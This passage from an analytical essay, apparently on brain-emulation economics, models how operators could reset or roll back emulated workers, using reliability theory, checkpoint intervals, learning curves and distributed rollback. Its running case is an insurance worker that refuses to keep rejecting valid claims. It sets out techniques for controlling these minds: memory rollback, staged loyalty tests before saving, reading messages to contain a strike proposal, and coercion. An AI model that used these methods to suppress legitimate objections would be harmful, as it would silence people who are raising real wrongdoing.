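Maintenance engineers reached these results long before anyone applied them to emulations. Under an age-replacement policy, an engineer replaces a part when it fails or reaches a fixed age, whichever comes first. Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan treated such policies in *Mathematical Theory of Reliability*, and in *Classes of distributions applicable in replacement with renewal theory implications* (1972), Marshall and Proschan studied the kinds of lifetime to which they apply. An operator that restores a worker every ten days, and also whenever it refuses, follows an age-replacement policy with a snapshot as the spare part. Replacing a part early prevents failures only if the part wears out, and it is worthwhile only if a planned replacement costs less than a failure.

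The formula implies that resetting at day τ postpones resistance if a worker that has lasted τ days has less time left before it resists, on average, than a fresh one. After ten days, the aggrieved worker has 79 days left on average, against 89 for a fresh copy, so resetting it postpones resistance. The shocked worker has 131 days left because it has survived its riskiest period, so resetting it hastens resistance.

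Physicists and computer scientists usually study the opposite problem. They want a process to finish sooner, for example a search program that may be stuck in a part of the problem where there is no solution. They call a restart beneficial when it brings the end nearer, which for our operator is the bad outcome. Reuveni (2015) points out in *Optimal stochastic restart renders fluctuations in first passage times universal* that restarting can lengthen the process, shorten it or make no difference.

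Their best-known criterion concerns restarts that are rare and come at random times. Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, show that if restarts happen at a small constant rate r, the average time to the end is approximately

μ + ½(μ² − σ²) r,

where μ is the average without restarts and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times vary. So rare random restarts shorten the average when the standard deviation exceeds the mean and lengthen it when the mean is larger. The aggrieved worker's standard deviation is 46 days, well below its mean of 89. The shocked worker's is 198 days. With one random restart per thousand days, the aggrieved worker's average goes up from 89 days to 91 and the shocked worker's comes down to 77.

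Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021), in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, explain why with a bus stop. If the gaps between buses vary, a passenger who turns up at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one. The average wait is therefore

(μ / 2) × (1 + σ² / μ²),

which is longer than the average gap whenever σ exceeds μ. A random restart is like the passenger, since it is more likely to interrupt a long run than a short one, and it exchanges whatever time was left in that run for a fresh start. For the aggrieved worker the exchange is 56 remaining days for 89 new ones. For the shocked worker it is 266 days for 89. (Pal and colleagues use a distribution of the shocked worker's shape as an example and print an average wait of about 1.6 times the mean gap. Their own formula gives three times, and the smaller figure seems to come from forgetting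 to square a term.)

The criterion covers only rare restarts, and a worker whose hazard rate first rises and then falls shows how badly it can mislead an operator that resets often. Such a worker might grow angrier for two months as it learned how the firm operates and then, if it had not refused by that time, become resigned. One of Eliazar and Reuveni's examples has this form:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / 56.4)²),

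with the scale chosen here to give the usual average of 88.6 days. Its standard deviation is infinite, because a few workers last an extremely long time, so rare random restarts must hasten resistance. Yet resetting every ten days raises the average to about 325 days. Resetting every 56 days leaves it where it was, and resetting every 131 days lowers it to 78. Whether a schedule helps this worker's operator depends entirely on whether it interrupts the anger or the resignation.

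An average can also hide effects on the longest runs. Ten-day resets make the same worker more likely to last any given time up to about six and a half years, but less likely to last longer, because it never reaches the resigned state in which it might have worked for decades. This hardly matters here, since only about one worker in 1,900 would last six and a half years under either policy. In other cases, resets have a large effect on rare long runs but barely change the average, so an operator that cared most about extremes would have to calculate them separately.

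Resetting at random times gives operators no advantage in the average time before the worker resists. Pal and Reuveni prove that no random schedule shortens this average more than the best fixed interval does, and Eliazar and Reuveni report that the same holds for lengthening it.

### Rolling back only after a refusal

The operator in the insurance case waited for a refusal and then restored an old snapshot, rather than resetting on a schedule. Under that policy, how often refusals recur depends on the age of the snapshot, because the worker resumes its hazard curve from the day the operator saved the snapshot.

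If the operator restores the worker with the rising hazard to day 0 after each refusal, it refuses again after about 89 days on average, or roughly four times in a subjective year. If the operator restores it to day 60, to keep two months of learning, it refuses again after about 50 days, or seven times a year, because it already holds two months of grievance and its hazard rate starts at 1.2 per cent a day.

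Restoring the later snapshot on a schedule has limited benefit. If the operator restores day 60 every ten days, the average time to the next refusal is 77 days, compared with 1,002 when it restores day 0 at the same interval. Frequent resets keep the hazard from rising further, but they don't reduce it below the snapshot's level.

For the shocked worker, the advice is reversed. Restoring day 0 puts it through the shock again and gives 89 days, while restoring day 60 gives about 192. The operator should go back as little as possible, which also preserves more of the worker's learning.

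Reliability engineers have a similar range of choices. A minimal repair gets a failed machine running again but leaves its failure rate unchanged, much as restoring the worker to five minutes before the refusal would. *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure* (Nakagawa, 1981) also analyses maintenance that makes a machine younger by a fixed amount of time without making it new. Restoring the day-60 snapshot on day 89 makes the worker 29 days younger in the same way.

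The 50-day figure is probably too optimistic, though. It averages over all the ways the first 60 days could have gone without a refusal, but the operator's day-60 snapshot comes from a run that ended in a refusal 29 days later. If the worker had already seen an especially bad batch of files by day 60, the restored worker has seen them too, and will probably refuse sooner than an average worker of the same age. The problem gets worse the closer the snapshot is to the refusal. For a snapshot taken five minutes before, the same calculation would give about 41 days, which is implausible for a worker that was about to refuse.

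For day 0 this problem does not arise, since every run starts from the same state.

### Whether an hour is short enough

Some proposals would reset an emulation every subjective hour, assuming that values barely change in that time. Shulman's scheduled resets rely on a looser version of this assumption, since he specifies only a short period of work. Stable, thoughtful people in calm surroundings do seem to hold much the same values from one hour to the next, which supports the assumption. The operator arguably does not need to be certain that an hour is short enough, because values have less opportunity to change in an hour than in a year.

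That reply is right about drift, but resistance can have other causes. The insurance worker may have refused even though its values had not changed since day 0. A worker with fixed values could refuse within the hour if its task conflicted with those values, or if it realised that it would soon lose its memory of the hour and objected to that.

Which side of the dispute is right depends on the hazard rate at the start of the run. Eliazar and Reuveni show that as resets become more and more frequent, the average time until the process ends approaches 1 divided by that rate. If resistance comes only from slow change, the starting rate is close to zero and frequent resets work very well. With hourly resets, the aggrieved worker would last about 240,000 subjective days (some 650 years) on average before resisting, the worker that faces random provocation 89 days, and the shocked worker about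 32 hours.

Even a small starting rate leads to frequent refusals across a large workforce. Suppose a worker has a one in 10,000 chance of refusing in each fresh hour. With hourly resets, it would refuse about once in 10,000 subjective hours. That is over a year of its time, but only ten hours of clock time at the thousandfold speed Hanson expects. A thousand such workers would together refuse about once every 36 seconds.

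Hourly resets also fit very few jobs. A worker that has to build on what it did yesterday needs either a longer interval or notes from its earlier runs, and both weaken the assumption. People who find an hour impractical have suggested a subjective week, but that gives the worker far more time to change its mind. With notes, the worker starts each hour by reading about its earlier runs, so the hazard rate no longer returns to its day-0 value. Reading the notes also takes up more of the hour as they accumulate.

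This question would be easy to settle by experiment once emulated workers existed. An operator that ran 100 copies of a snapshot in the real job for ten subjective days should expect about one refusal from the aggrieved worker, 11 from the one facing random provocation and 38 from the shocked one. At Hanson's speed the trial would take about a quarter of an hour. Testing the hourly assumption would take more copies. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of refusal in a fresh hour was below one in 10,000, the operator would have to run about 30,000 copies for an hour and see no refusals.

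## What repeated rollback costs in work, skill and information

Ten-day resets would keep the aggrieved worker from refusing for about 1,000 days on average, and they would be an easy choice if restoring a worker were free. But every restoration throws something away. When the operator restores the insurance worker on day 89, it loses the work that existed only in the worker's head, such as a half-formed view of a disputed fire claim. It loses the skill that the worker gained after the snapshot. It may also lose what the refusal could have taught it about the way it rejects claims. (Work that the worker had already delivered to other people survives the rollback.)

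The evidence on these losses is uneven. Computer engineers have a well-tested rule for limiting the loss of unfinished work, and economists have measured how fast human workers learn a job. Nobody has measured the value of the information in an emulation's refusal, so the discussion of it here is based on argument.

### Unfinished work and how often to save

People who run long computer jobs have the same problem with unfinished work. If a program fails after nine hours, they can restart it from its last checkpoint and redo only the work since then. Saving more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes up more running time. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, John Young (1974) estimated how often to save so that the total time lost is smallest.

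Let C be the time one save takes, T the working time between saves, and μ the average time between failures. Saving uses up a fraction C/T of the time. A failure strikes at a random point between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work on average, and since one failure comes in every period of length μ, failures waste a fraction T/(2μ). The total waste is smallest when these two fractions are equal, which happens when

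T = √(2 × C × μ).

Young applied the rule to an IBM computer that failed about once every 14.7 hours of running time and took 15 seconds to save, and calculated that it should save every 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) reports that researchers and practitioners have used his interval for fifty years.

If saving the insurance worker takes five minutes and it refuses once every 89 eight-hour days, or 712 working hours, the rule gives √(2 × 1/12 × 712), which is about 10.9. The operator should therefore save the worker once every 11 working hours. About 1.5 per cent of the worker's time would be lost, half of it to saving and half to redoing work. Large computer systems now copy most of their state in the background and pause the program for only a few seconds. If the worker had to pause for five seconds, the operator should save it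 about every hour and a half.

These losses are small if the operator can use the newest snapshot. An operator that restores the day-0 snapshot loses the thinking behind every claim the worker had open. Written notes would help, though people write down conclusions more readily than suspicions. The operator could also store the day-89 mind and restart it to hand over its files, but the operator would then need help from a worker that had just refused to work.

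### What a worker learns on the job

Windshield installers provide some of the clearest evidence on how much skill a restored worker would lose. Shaw and Lazear (2007), in *Tenure and Output*, studied Safelite, an American firm whose installers drive to customers to replace their windshields. Installers mostly work alone, and the firm's computers recorded how many windshields each of them fitted. The study followed 1,225 installers from their first month at the firm, for up to 19 months, and used 8,527 monthly records. After a year, installers fitted 53 per cent more windshields a day than when they started.

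Shaw and Lazear compared each installer with the same person's earlier output. An operator needs this comparison because rollback restores an earlier state of the same mind. Pooling all the installers would have exaggerated how much they learned, since the least productive ones tended to leave early.

Some of the 53 per cent may come from effort rather than skill. Shaw and Lazear suggest that new installers might have worked harder once they saw that those who kept their jobs earned more. This makes little difference to the operator at first, because restoring the day-0 worker brings back its day-0 effort as well as its skill.

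The simplicity of the job matters more. Fitting a windshield takes less learning than most office work, and Shaw and Lazear expect learning in complex jobs to take longer and add more. *Tenure and output*, the journal version (Shaw and Lazear, 2008), places the steep part of the learning curve in the first eight months. Andrew Weiss, who studied newly hired production workers, found large gains in the first few months and no noticeable gains after six months. An insurance assessor would probably keep learning for longer than either group.

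A restored worker keeps the experience it had before the snapshot, so the skill it loses depends on how well that experience substitutes for time in the job. Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of firms about this in *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*. The answers indicated that earlier experience is a far from perfect substitute, and that how well it substitutes varies greatly between jobs. A worker whose scanned original had spent twenty years in insurance would therefore still have to relearn its firm's software and rules, though it might do so faster than a novice.

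The firm keeps some of what a worker learns, even after a rollback. Economists have disagreed about how well firms retain such knowledge. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) concluded that Lockheed had forgotten much of what it learned while building airliners. Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011) describes a challenge to this view by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. They examined costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and at McDonnell Douglas, where Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. After accounting for strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for spare parts, the three found little forgetting by the firm.

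During the strikes, supervisors preserved the knowledge by keeping the production lines going. In the same way, the insurance worker's colleagues could help it relearn the job after a rollback, and the firm would still have its manuals. But strikers return remembering most of their work, whereas the restored worker remembers nothing it learned after the snapshot. If the operator restored the whole office, supervisors included, nobody would be left to teach the others. The aircraft evidence therefore suggests that the firm loses less from restoring one worker among many than the worker's own learning curve implies, but it is weak evidence about restoring all of them.

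Time in a job does not always improve a worker, either. Shaw and Lazear found that output at Safelite peaked in workers' second year and then declined. Among installers on piece rates (pay for each windshield fitted), it fell over the long run from 2.9 windshields a day to 2. They thought this was more likely due to declining effort, perhaps from boredom, than to fading skill. If an emulated worker declined in the same way, an operator could use one of Shulman's resets for rest to restore it to its second-year snapshot, raising its output by almost half.

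Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. The kind of learning they forgo raised output at Safelite by a factor of about 1.5. On a job like Safelite's, even a spur copied from an untrained worker would produce more for the money than an experienced employee, as long as the work came in short independent pieces. Copying the spurs from a trained worker, as in Shulman's scheme, would limit the loss to what the spurs might have learned themselves. Assessing insurance claims is harder to split into independent pieces, because a good assessor notices when a claim resembles one from last month.

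A simple curve can represent the learning of a worker in the insurance job. Let its output on day t, as a share of full skill, be

1 − 0.35e^(−t/90).

The worker starts at 65 per cent of full skill, because 1/1.53 is about 0.65. After eight months, or about 170 working days, it has closed 85 per cent of the gap. The Safelite data support the starting level, but the time constant of 90 working days is a round number chosen for illustration, and Weiss's production workers learned faster.

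The skill lost in a rollback is the extra shortfall that the worker has to go through again. Going back from day b to day a costs

0.35 × 90 × (e^(−a/90) − e^(−b/90))

days of full-skill output. Restoring the day-89 worker to day 0 costs about 20 days, and restoring it to day 60 costs about four and a half.

### When the newest snapshot already holds the grievance

Going back five minutes would lose almost no skill, but it would return a worker that was about to refuse. Engineers face a similar problem with errors that they notice late. In an example from *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017), an error corrupts a program's data just before the system saves its second checkpoint, and the system detects the error just after. The newest checkpoint now contains the corrupted data, so the system has to go back to the one before. If detection never takes longer than the time between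 two saves, keeping the latest two checkpoints is enough.

A grievance can stay hidden for much longer than 11 hours. Suppose the worker first suspected on day 50 that the firm was deliberately rejecting good claims, became sure on day 80, and refused on day 89. With a save every 11 hours, the operator would have about six snapshots from after the worker became sure, and more than twenty from when it only suspected.

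Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) show in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that, to a first approximation, Young's interval is still best even with such delays, because a delay in noticing an error wastes the same amount of time however often the program saves. Earlier researchers were therefore mistaken in proposing to save less often when errors take longer to notice.

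What the delay changes is the number of snapshots that the operator has to keep. If delays average d and vary in the way random waiting times typically do (an exponential distribution), the chance that an error is older than all of the last k snapshots is at most

e^(−(k−1)T/d).

If the worker's grievance takes ten working days on average to lead to a refusal, this limit is 87 per cent with two snapshots 11 hours apart. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the operator would have to keep 35 snapshots reaching back over 46 working days. At the storage rate that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a mouse-scale model, 35 human snapshots would take between 46 and 91 petabytes.

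Even with 35 snapshots, the operator would not know which one to use, because it can't see when the grievance began. Aupy and colleagues point out the same gap in earlier work on computer errors. They solve it by checking the state for errors immediately before saving it, so the last saved copy is always sound. An operator could do something similar by giving a copy of the worker a staged batch of unfair rejections before each save, and keeping the snapshot only if the copy kept working.

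This test would help less than a check for corrupted data, because a grievance, unlike a memory error, comes in degrees. The worker of day 79 might pass because it was not yet sure, and still refuse after reading one more file. Young's rule also assumes that failures come at random, though Young admitted that in practice they cluster because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't." The operator in the insurance case has the same problem.

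### Skill against calm

Restoring an older snapshot loses more skill but leaves the worker further from refusing. The aggrieved worker, for example, refuses after 89 days on average when restored to day 0 and after about 50 when restored to day 60. With the day 0 snapshot, averaging the learning curve over days 0 to 89 gives 78 per cent of full output, with about 11 refusals per 1,000 days. With the day 60 snapshot, averaging it over days 60 to 110 gives 86 per cent, with 20 refusals per 1,000 days.

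Which is better depends on how much the operator loses from a refusal apart from the worker's skill. Those losses might include delays to customers and time spent finding out what happened and rereading open files. The last two columns of the table deduct five or twenty days of full-skill output for each refusal.

| Snapshot restored | Days to next refusal | Average output | Refusals per 1,000 days | Output if each refusal costs 5 days | Output if each refusal costs 20 days |
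|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, after each refusal | 89 | 78% | 11 | 72% | 55% |
| Day 30, after each refusal | 65 | 82% | 15 | 74% | 51% |
| Day 60, after each refusal | 50 | 86% | 20 | 76% | 46% |
| Day 80, after each refusal | 43 | 89% | 23 | 77% | 42% |
| Day 60, every ten days | 77 | 83% | 13 | 77% | 57% |
| Day 0, every ten days | 1,002 | 67% | 1 | 66% | 65% |

If refusals lose little output, the operator should keep the worker's skill and accept more of them. If they lose a lot, the operator does best with a worker that is always new to the job and hardly ever refuses, even though this gives up a third of its potential output. When the choice is between restoring day 0 and day 60 after each refusal, the two options break even when a refusal loses nearly ten days of output.

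For the workers restored after a refusal, these averages are calculated as if each run lasted exactly its mean length. Real runs would vary, and workers would spend a larger share of the long ones at high skill. Accounting for this variation raises the day-0 figure from 78 to 79 per cent and the day-60 figure from 86 to 88, and hardly changes the break-even point.

More seriously, the 50 days are probably optimistic for a snapshot from a run that ended in refusal on day 89. If the worker restored to day 60 lasted only 29 days each time, it would produce 85 per cent of full output and refuse 34 times in 1,000 days. Day 0 would then be the better choice if each refusal lost more than three days of work.

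Every policy that goes back to day 0 looks much worse in a job that takes longer to learn. Suppose the worker starts at 40 per cent of full skill and improves more slowly, with 250 in place of 90 in the formula. Restoring day 0 after each refusal would then keep its average output at about 50 per cent for as long as the refusals continued, and restoring day 60 would raise that to only 57 per cent. The operator would have a strong reason to find out why its workers refuse.

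### What the operator could learn from a refusal

The table lists refusals only as costs, but a refusal can also give managers useful information. The insurance worker had read hundreds of files and concluded that the firm was rejecting claims it ought to pay. If the worker was right, the firm may face lawsuits, and its managers may not know it.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways managers learn that their organisation is getting worse. Its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or complain, which he calls voice. An employee who objects to the way a firm treats claimants can do either. The emulated worker can't leave, because the operator controls the hardware it runs on. It can only use voice, and refusing to assess any more claims is a strong form of that.

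Hirschman also explained how an organisation can stop hearing about its failures. His best-known case is the Nigerian railways, which served their customers badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service moved their goods to the roads, so the railways lost the people most likely to press for improvement. The lost revenue did little to alarm the managers because the state could make up the difference. An operator that restores day 0 after each refusal is in a similar position. It removes the worker when that worker knows most about the problem, and the fresh copy fills the gap so quickly that nobody in management notices the loss.

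The operator keeps its own records after a rollback, so it still knows that the worker refused and, if it asked, why. It loses the details behind those reasons, such as which files seemed wrong and what they had in common, unless the worker wrote them down or the operator stored the day-89 mind. If software automatically restores workers whenever their output stops, the managers might not even find out that anyone refused.

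Whether a refusal is worth investigating depends on how often refusals expose real problems. As an invented example, suppose an investigation takes five days of work, and one refusal in ten exposes a fault that would lose the firm 100 days of output if left alone. Each investigation then saves ten days of output on average, so the operator would gain from investigating even if most refusals were groundless. At 11 refusals per 1,000 days, it would expect to find about one such fault per worker in that time.

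Ten-day resets do worse here than rollback after a refusal. A worker that goes back to day 0 every ten days hardly ever refuses, because it never reads enough files to see the pattern. The firm could reject good claims for years without any of its assessors being able to notice. Ten-day resets, the bottom row of the table, otherwise look like the best policy for an operator that fears refusals, so this drawback is easy to miss.

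Refusals by copies of one worker are also limited as evidence. If fifty copies read different files and all refuse, the operator has strong evidence that something in the files provokes this particular mind, but much less evidence that the mind is right, since all fifty share the same temperament and blind spots. A refusal by an emulation of someone else would add more evidence than a refusal by another copy.

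### Coercion, pay or a different worker

Instead of rolling back a worker that refuses, an operator could change the conditions, pay more or put another emulation in the job. In 2016, Hanson and his fellow economist Bryan Caplan debated whether the owners of emulations would profit from forcing them to work. They were discussing threats of pain, which are much harsher than rollback, but rollback has many of the same drawbacks.

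Caplan expected that most people would not see emulations as human and that the law would therefore not protect them. In his view, the only self-interested reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know how much each one can do. Copying would solve that, because an owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and punish any later copy that fell short. He also thought owners would choose docile brains to copy, so organised rebellion would be unlikely.

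Hanson answered that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work, and that employers who want careful or creative work mostly rely on other motives. Caplan replied that this research covers workers who are free to quit. His counterexample was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists worked in fear of death and still built a bomb quickly. He called it a single but powerful example.

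In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson tested Caplan's claim against history with what he called a quick review of research on slavery. He found that owners used close control and frequent pain for work like mining, rowing galleys and picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs, or with good chances to escape or commit sabotage, more often kept some control over how they worked and some of what they earned. In the American South, buyers paid more for slaves with artisan skills and for those guaranteed not to run away. Hanson concluded that full control would probably be efficient for some jobs in an economy of emulations but not for most, because most would be complex. He thought debt or partial control would be more efficient for typical jobs, and he doubted that adding slavery to either would help much, because slavery hurts motivation.

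The historical evidence favours Hanson on complex work, but Caplan could object that no slaveholder could copy a worker and measure what it was capable of, as an operator with snapshots could. Such tests work best, though, for things the operator already knows to look for, like the number of claims assessed per day. An assessor that fears punishment could meet any such target by rejecting whichever claims management seemed to want rejected, and the operator would learn about the mistakes from its customers.

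In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey wrote that if a human owner checked on workers once a day, an emulation running at around a thousand times human speed would go three or four years of its own time between inspections. He compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of earlier centuries. A worker could quietly stop making an effort for years of its own time before a human noticed, and nearly all the recent snapshots would by then contain the change. Operators would need other emulations, or software, to watch the workers.

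#### What each alternative would cost

Money can get more work out of people without threats. Starting in 1994, Safelite moved its installers from hourly pay to piece rates, with a guaranteed minimum of 11 dollars an hour. Shaw and Lazear found that experienced installers produced 18 per cent more after the switch and concluded that they had not been working as hard before. Rollback could not have achieved this, since a restored worker on the old pay would have had the same reason to hold back. But a bonus for each claim would not resolve the insurance worker's objection to cheating claimants.

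Whether forcing emulations to work unpaid is profitable depends on the wages they would otherwise earn. Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware, and thinks low wages would remove most of the profit in owning slaves. An unpaid worker still needs hardware, so coercion saves only the part of the wage above that cost. If wages were 10 per cent above hardware costs and a fully skilled worker's output was worth its wage, coercion would save 9 per cent of the output's value. Restoring day 0 after every refusal loses 22 per cent. An operator that used rollback to coerce unpaid workers would break even only if wages were about 29 per cent above hardware costs, before counting the cost of each refusal. If wages were four times hardware costs, the top of Hanson's range, coercion would save 75 per cent, far more than rollback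 loses. Hanson's range is therefore too wide to show whether coercion would be profitable.

It is easier to estimate whether changing the conditions is worthwhile. With rollback to day 0, the insurance firm loses about 222 days of full-skill output per worker in every 1,000 days. If paying the claims it ought to pay costs less per assessor than that output is worth, the firm should pay them, which would also avoid the lawsuits. With rollback to day 60, the loss is about 138 days, so the case for change is weaker, though this figure omits the losses from each refusal.

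The operator could also train an emulation of someone else. Training it from scratch loses 31.5 days of output on the learning curve used here, compared with about 20 for each rollback to day 0. If the new worker never refuses, the switch saves output overall once it has prevented two refusals. The operator could spread the lost output across a whole office by saving the trained worker and copying it. Hanson expects emulations to want trainees who vary widely and workers who hardly vary at all, which makes sense if employers train many candidates and copy the best.

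Who counts as the best worker matters a great deal in the insurance case. Caplan expects owners to choose docile people, and operators would not need to roll back workers who were docile enough. Hanson doubts that employers would choose docile workers. In the personality research he consulted, docility belongs to a trait that correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but more strongly with neuroticism, which hurts. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he adds that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asks Caplan for evidence that robot-like workers would produce more in modern jobs. An operator that picked its assessors for docility would get fewer refusals and keep all their skill, but the assessors would go on rejecting valid claims until a customer or a court objected.

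## What rollback does not erase: messages, colleagues and finished work

Rolling the insurance worker back to day 0 changes only the worker. Claimants keep the letters it wrote them, and the claims it approved stay paid. Its two friends still remember what it told them about the firm. If the worker spread its objection before day 89, rollback does not affect the people who heard it.

Engineers met this problem when they began to run one program on many machines. The program's parts, called processes, send each other messages. When one process crashes and goes back to an old checkpoint, the others have already acted on the messages it sent since then. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews the ways of dealing with this. Its results are solid for computer processes, but applying them to an office of emulated workers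 is an argument by analogy.

### Messages that nobody remembers sending

The central idea is a consistent state, in which every message that one process's state shows as received is also shown as sent in the sender's state. In a correct run, a message could never be received without being sent. A message shown as sent but not yet received is harmless, because it may still be on its way.

Suppose the insurance worker emailed one of its friends on day 80 with a list of claims the firm should have paid. After the rollback to day 0, the friend still has the email, but the worker has never heard of those claims. If the operator had restored the friend instead, the worker would remember an email the friend had never seen, and would probably send it again. Most conversations go both ways, so restoring either party leaves the other with replies that their author can't remember giving.

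In lecture slides, Gribble (2004) calls a process in the friend's position an orphan. Elnozahy and colleagues use the word for systems that log messages. In these systems, a message is an orphan if the restored sender can't be relied on to produce it again, and a process that has received one becomes an orphan too. The friend fits both definitions.

Engineers have to repair an inconsistent state because a program that continues from one may give wrong answers. An office can carry on in one for years, with the friend knowing something the worker doesn't. This is a problem for the operator because the friend may mention it.

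### How one rollback leads to others

Engineers repair this by also rolling back the receiver to a point before the message arrived. That can undo messages the receiver sent, so their recipients have to go back too. If each process saves its state independently, this can continue until every process is back at the start, which is called the domino effect.

Here is how it might go with three assessors, Ruth, Omar and Lena, whom the firm saves every four days but on different days.

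- Ruth has snapshots from days 82 and 86, Lena from days 83 and 87, and Omar from days 84 and 88.
- Lena wrote to Ruth on day 84, Omar wrote to Lena on day 85, and Ruth wrote to Omar on day 87.

On day 89 Ruth refuses to work, and the operator restores her to day 86. This undoes a message she sent to Omar. His day-88 snapshot contains that message, so he has to go back to day 84. That undoes his message to Lena, which is in her day-87 snapshot, so she goes back to day 83. That undoes Lena's message to Ruth, which is in Ruth's day-86 snapshot, so Ruth has to go back again, to day 82. The operator meant to undo three days of one worker's work and has undone seven of Ruth's, six of Lena's and five of Omar's. A few more badly timed messages would have sent all three back to day 0.

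The rule counts every message, including one about lunch. An operator cares only about messages that could bring the trouble back, so it could stop much sooner if it knew which ones those were. To find out, it would have to read everything the three had said to each other and guess how each of them had interpreted it.

The usual way to prevent the domino effect is to save everybody at the same moment. In the simplest version, a coordinator tells all the processes to stop. Each clears the messages already under way, saves its state provisionally and reports back. When all have reported, the coordinator tells them to make the new save permanent and carry on. A rollback then returns everybody to the last shared save and no further. A refinement involves only the processes that have been in touch with the coordinator, directly or through others, since the last save, but in an office where people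 talk all day, that would soon include everyone.

One recovery method leaves colleagues undisturbed, but it doesn't help the operator. The system logs every message that a process receives. After a crash, it restores the old checkpoint and replays the log in the original order. The process returns to its state just before the crash, having sent the same messages again, so the other processes need not change. Engineers want this because the crash was an accident and the work before it was good. But replaying the insurance worker's 89 days exactly would end in the same refusal. The operator could leave the doubtful claims out of the replay, but then the worker would write different emails from the ones its friends remember.

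### Letters, payments and old files

Some messages go to people whom the operator can't restore. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't undo a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover money it has paid out. They treat the outside world as a process that never rolls back. Before a system sends a message to the outside world, it must make sure that it can always recover the state from which it sent the message. They call this the output commit problem.

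A computer system solves this problem by saving its state, or enough of a log to rebuild it, before it sends the output. That wouldn't work for the insurance firm, because the operator may choose to go back past any number of saves. The firm would have to hold each letter until it was confident it would never restore the worker to a time before the letter. If a hidden grievance takes ten working days on average to become a refusal, as in the earlier example, the firm would have to hold letters for 46 working days to have a 99 per cent chance that a worker that already held a grievance when it wrote a letter would refuse before the letter went out.

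A delay in the worker's messages matters more to recipients who run faster. At Hanson's thousandfold speed, 46 days of the worker's time is a little over an hour of clock time, which a human claimant wouldn't notice. An emulated colleague running at the worker's speed would wait 46 of its own days for every answer. The operator could therefore easily hold back messages to humans, but doing the same with messages to colleagues would hardly be practical.

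Incoming messages need similar care because the sender may not be able to repeat them. The usual practice is to store each input before the program acts on it. After a rollback, an insurer that hadn't recorded its calls would have to ask a widow to describe her husband's death again.

Finished work can also revive the worker's grievance. Suppose a claimant appeals and the firm assigns the file to the restored worker. The worker finds its own assessment, dated two months after its last memory, recommending payment, along with a manager's rejection. From this one file, the worker can infer that it has done this job before and that the firm overruled it. The firm can't destroy the old assessments because it needs them to answer appeals. It could remove the author's name, but people tend to recognise their own reasoning. It could also send appeals to someone else, who would then see the rejections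 accumulate.

### A strike proposed by one of five

Ruth, Omar and Lena have shared an office since day 0 with two other assessors, Piet and Joan. Each of the five is an emulation of a different person. At lunch on day 89, Ruth proposes that they all stop work until the firm pays the claims it ought to pay. Omar agrees at once, Lena wants to think about it, and Piet is against it. Joan says little, and tells the manager that afternoon. The operator restores Ruth to day 0 but does not roll back the other four.

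Rollback has erased the strike proposal from Ruth's memory, but four colleagues still remember it. Omar still agrees with it. Lena is still deciding, and now she must also consider that Ruth came to work on day 90 and didn't recognise her. Piet objected to striking, but he may object to the rollback as well. Joan knows that her report led to the rollback. If these four do strike, the firm's only remaining assessor will be a beginner.

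Any of the four might tell Ruth. Omar could simply repeat what she said at lunch, and the argument would probably appeal to her because it was hers. But she might also distrust a stranger who claims to be quoting her, and she hasn't read the files that convinced her the first time. If Omar showed her the files, she could reach on her first morning a view that had originally taken her three months. If each of the four had a 30 per cent chance of telling her, independently of the others, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one would. How she would react to learning that she had been restored is a separate question, which bears on whether the threat of rollback deters anyone.

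The operator could forbid the four to speak about it and read their messages to check. It could also move Ruth to an office where nobody had met her. The move would keep the news from her, at least for a while, but the other four would still know.

So the operator may decide to restore all five. The table compares the options, using the learning curve from the insurance example to estimate the skill lost.

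| Who goes back, and how far | Who remembers the proposal | Skill lost, in days of full output |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, to that morning | The other four | Almost none |
| Ruth, to day 0 | The other four | About 20 |
| All five, to that morning | Nobody, but Ruth is about to make it | Almost none |
| All five, to day 60 | Nobody | About 22 |
| All five, to day 0 | Nobody | About 100 |

The third row loses little time but would achieve almost nothing, because Ruth would go to the same lunch with the same thing to say. Cutting the lunch break would only postpone the conversation until the five next met. The fourth row loses only 22 days, but it relies on all five having been content on day 60. If Lena already had doubts by then, she would keep them and might propose the strike herself next time.

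All of this assumes that nobody else heard about the proposal. If everyone who hears of it tells three new people each day, four people know after one day, counting Ruth, and 256 know after four days. Real gossip would spread more slowly, since people tend to tell those who already know. But four subjective days take less than six minutes of clock time at Hanson's speed, so the whole firm could hear during a human manager's coffee break.

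An operator that restored workers one at a time to remove the news might even restore the same worker repeatedly. Elnozahy and colleagues describe this problem in computer systems where each process that rolls back announces it to the others. A process may roll back a little when it receives news of one rollback, then have to roll back further when it receives news of an earlier one. In the worst arrangement of five processes, the last rolls back eight times because of a single failure. Engineers avoid this by announcing the original failure to every process, so that each can roll back far enough the first time. The operator could likewise work out who had heard the news, and when, before restoring anyone. The news would keep spreading in the meantime unless the operator first paused the whole office.

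### Notes to the next run

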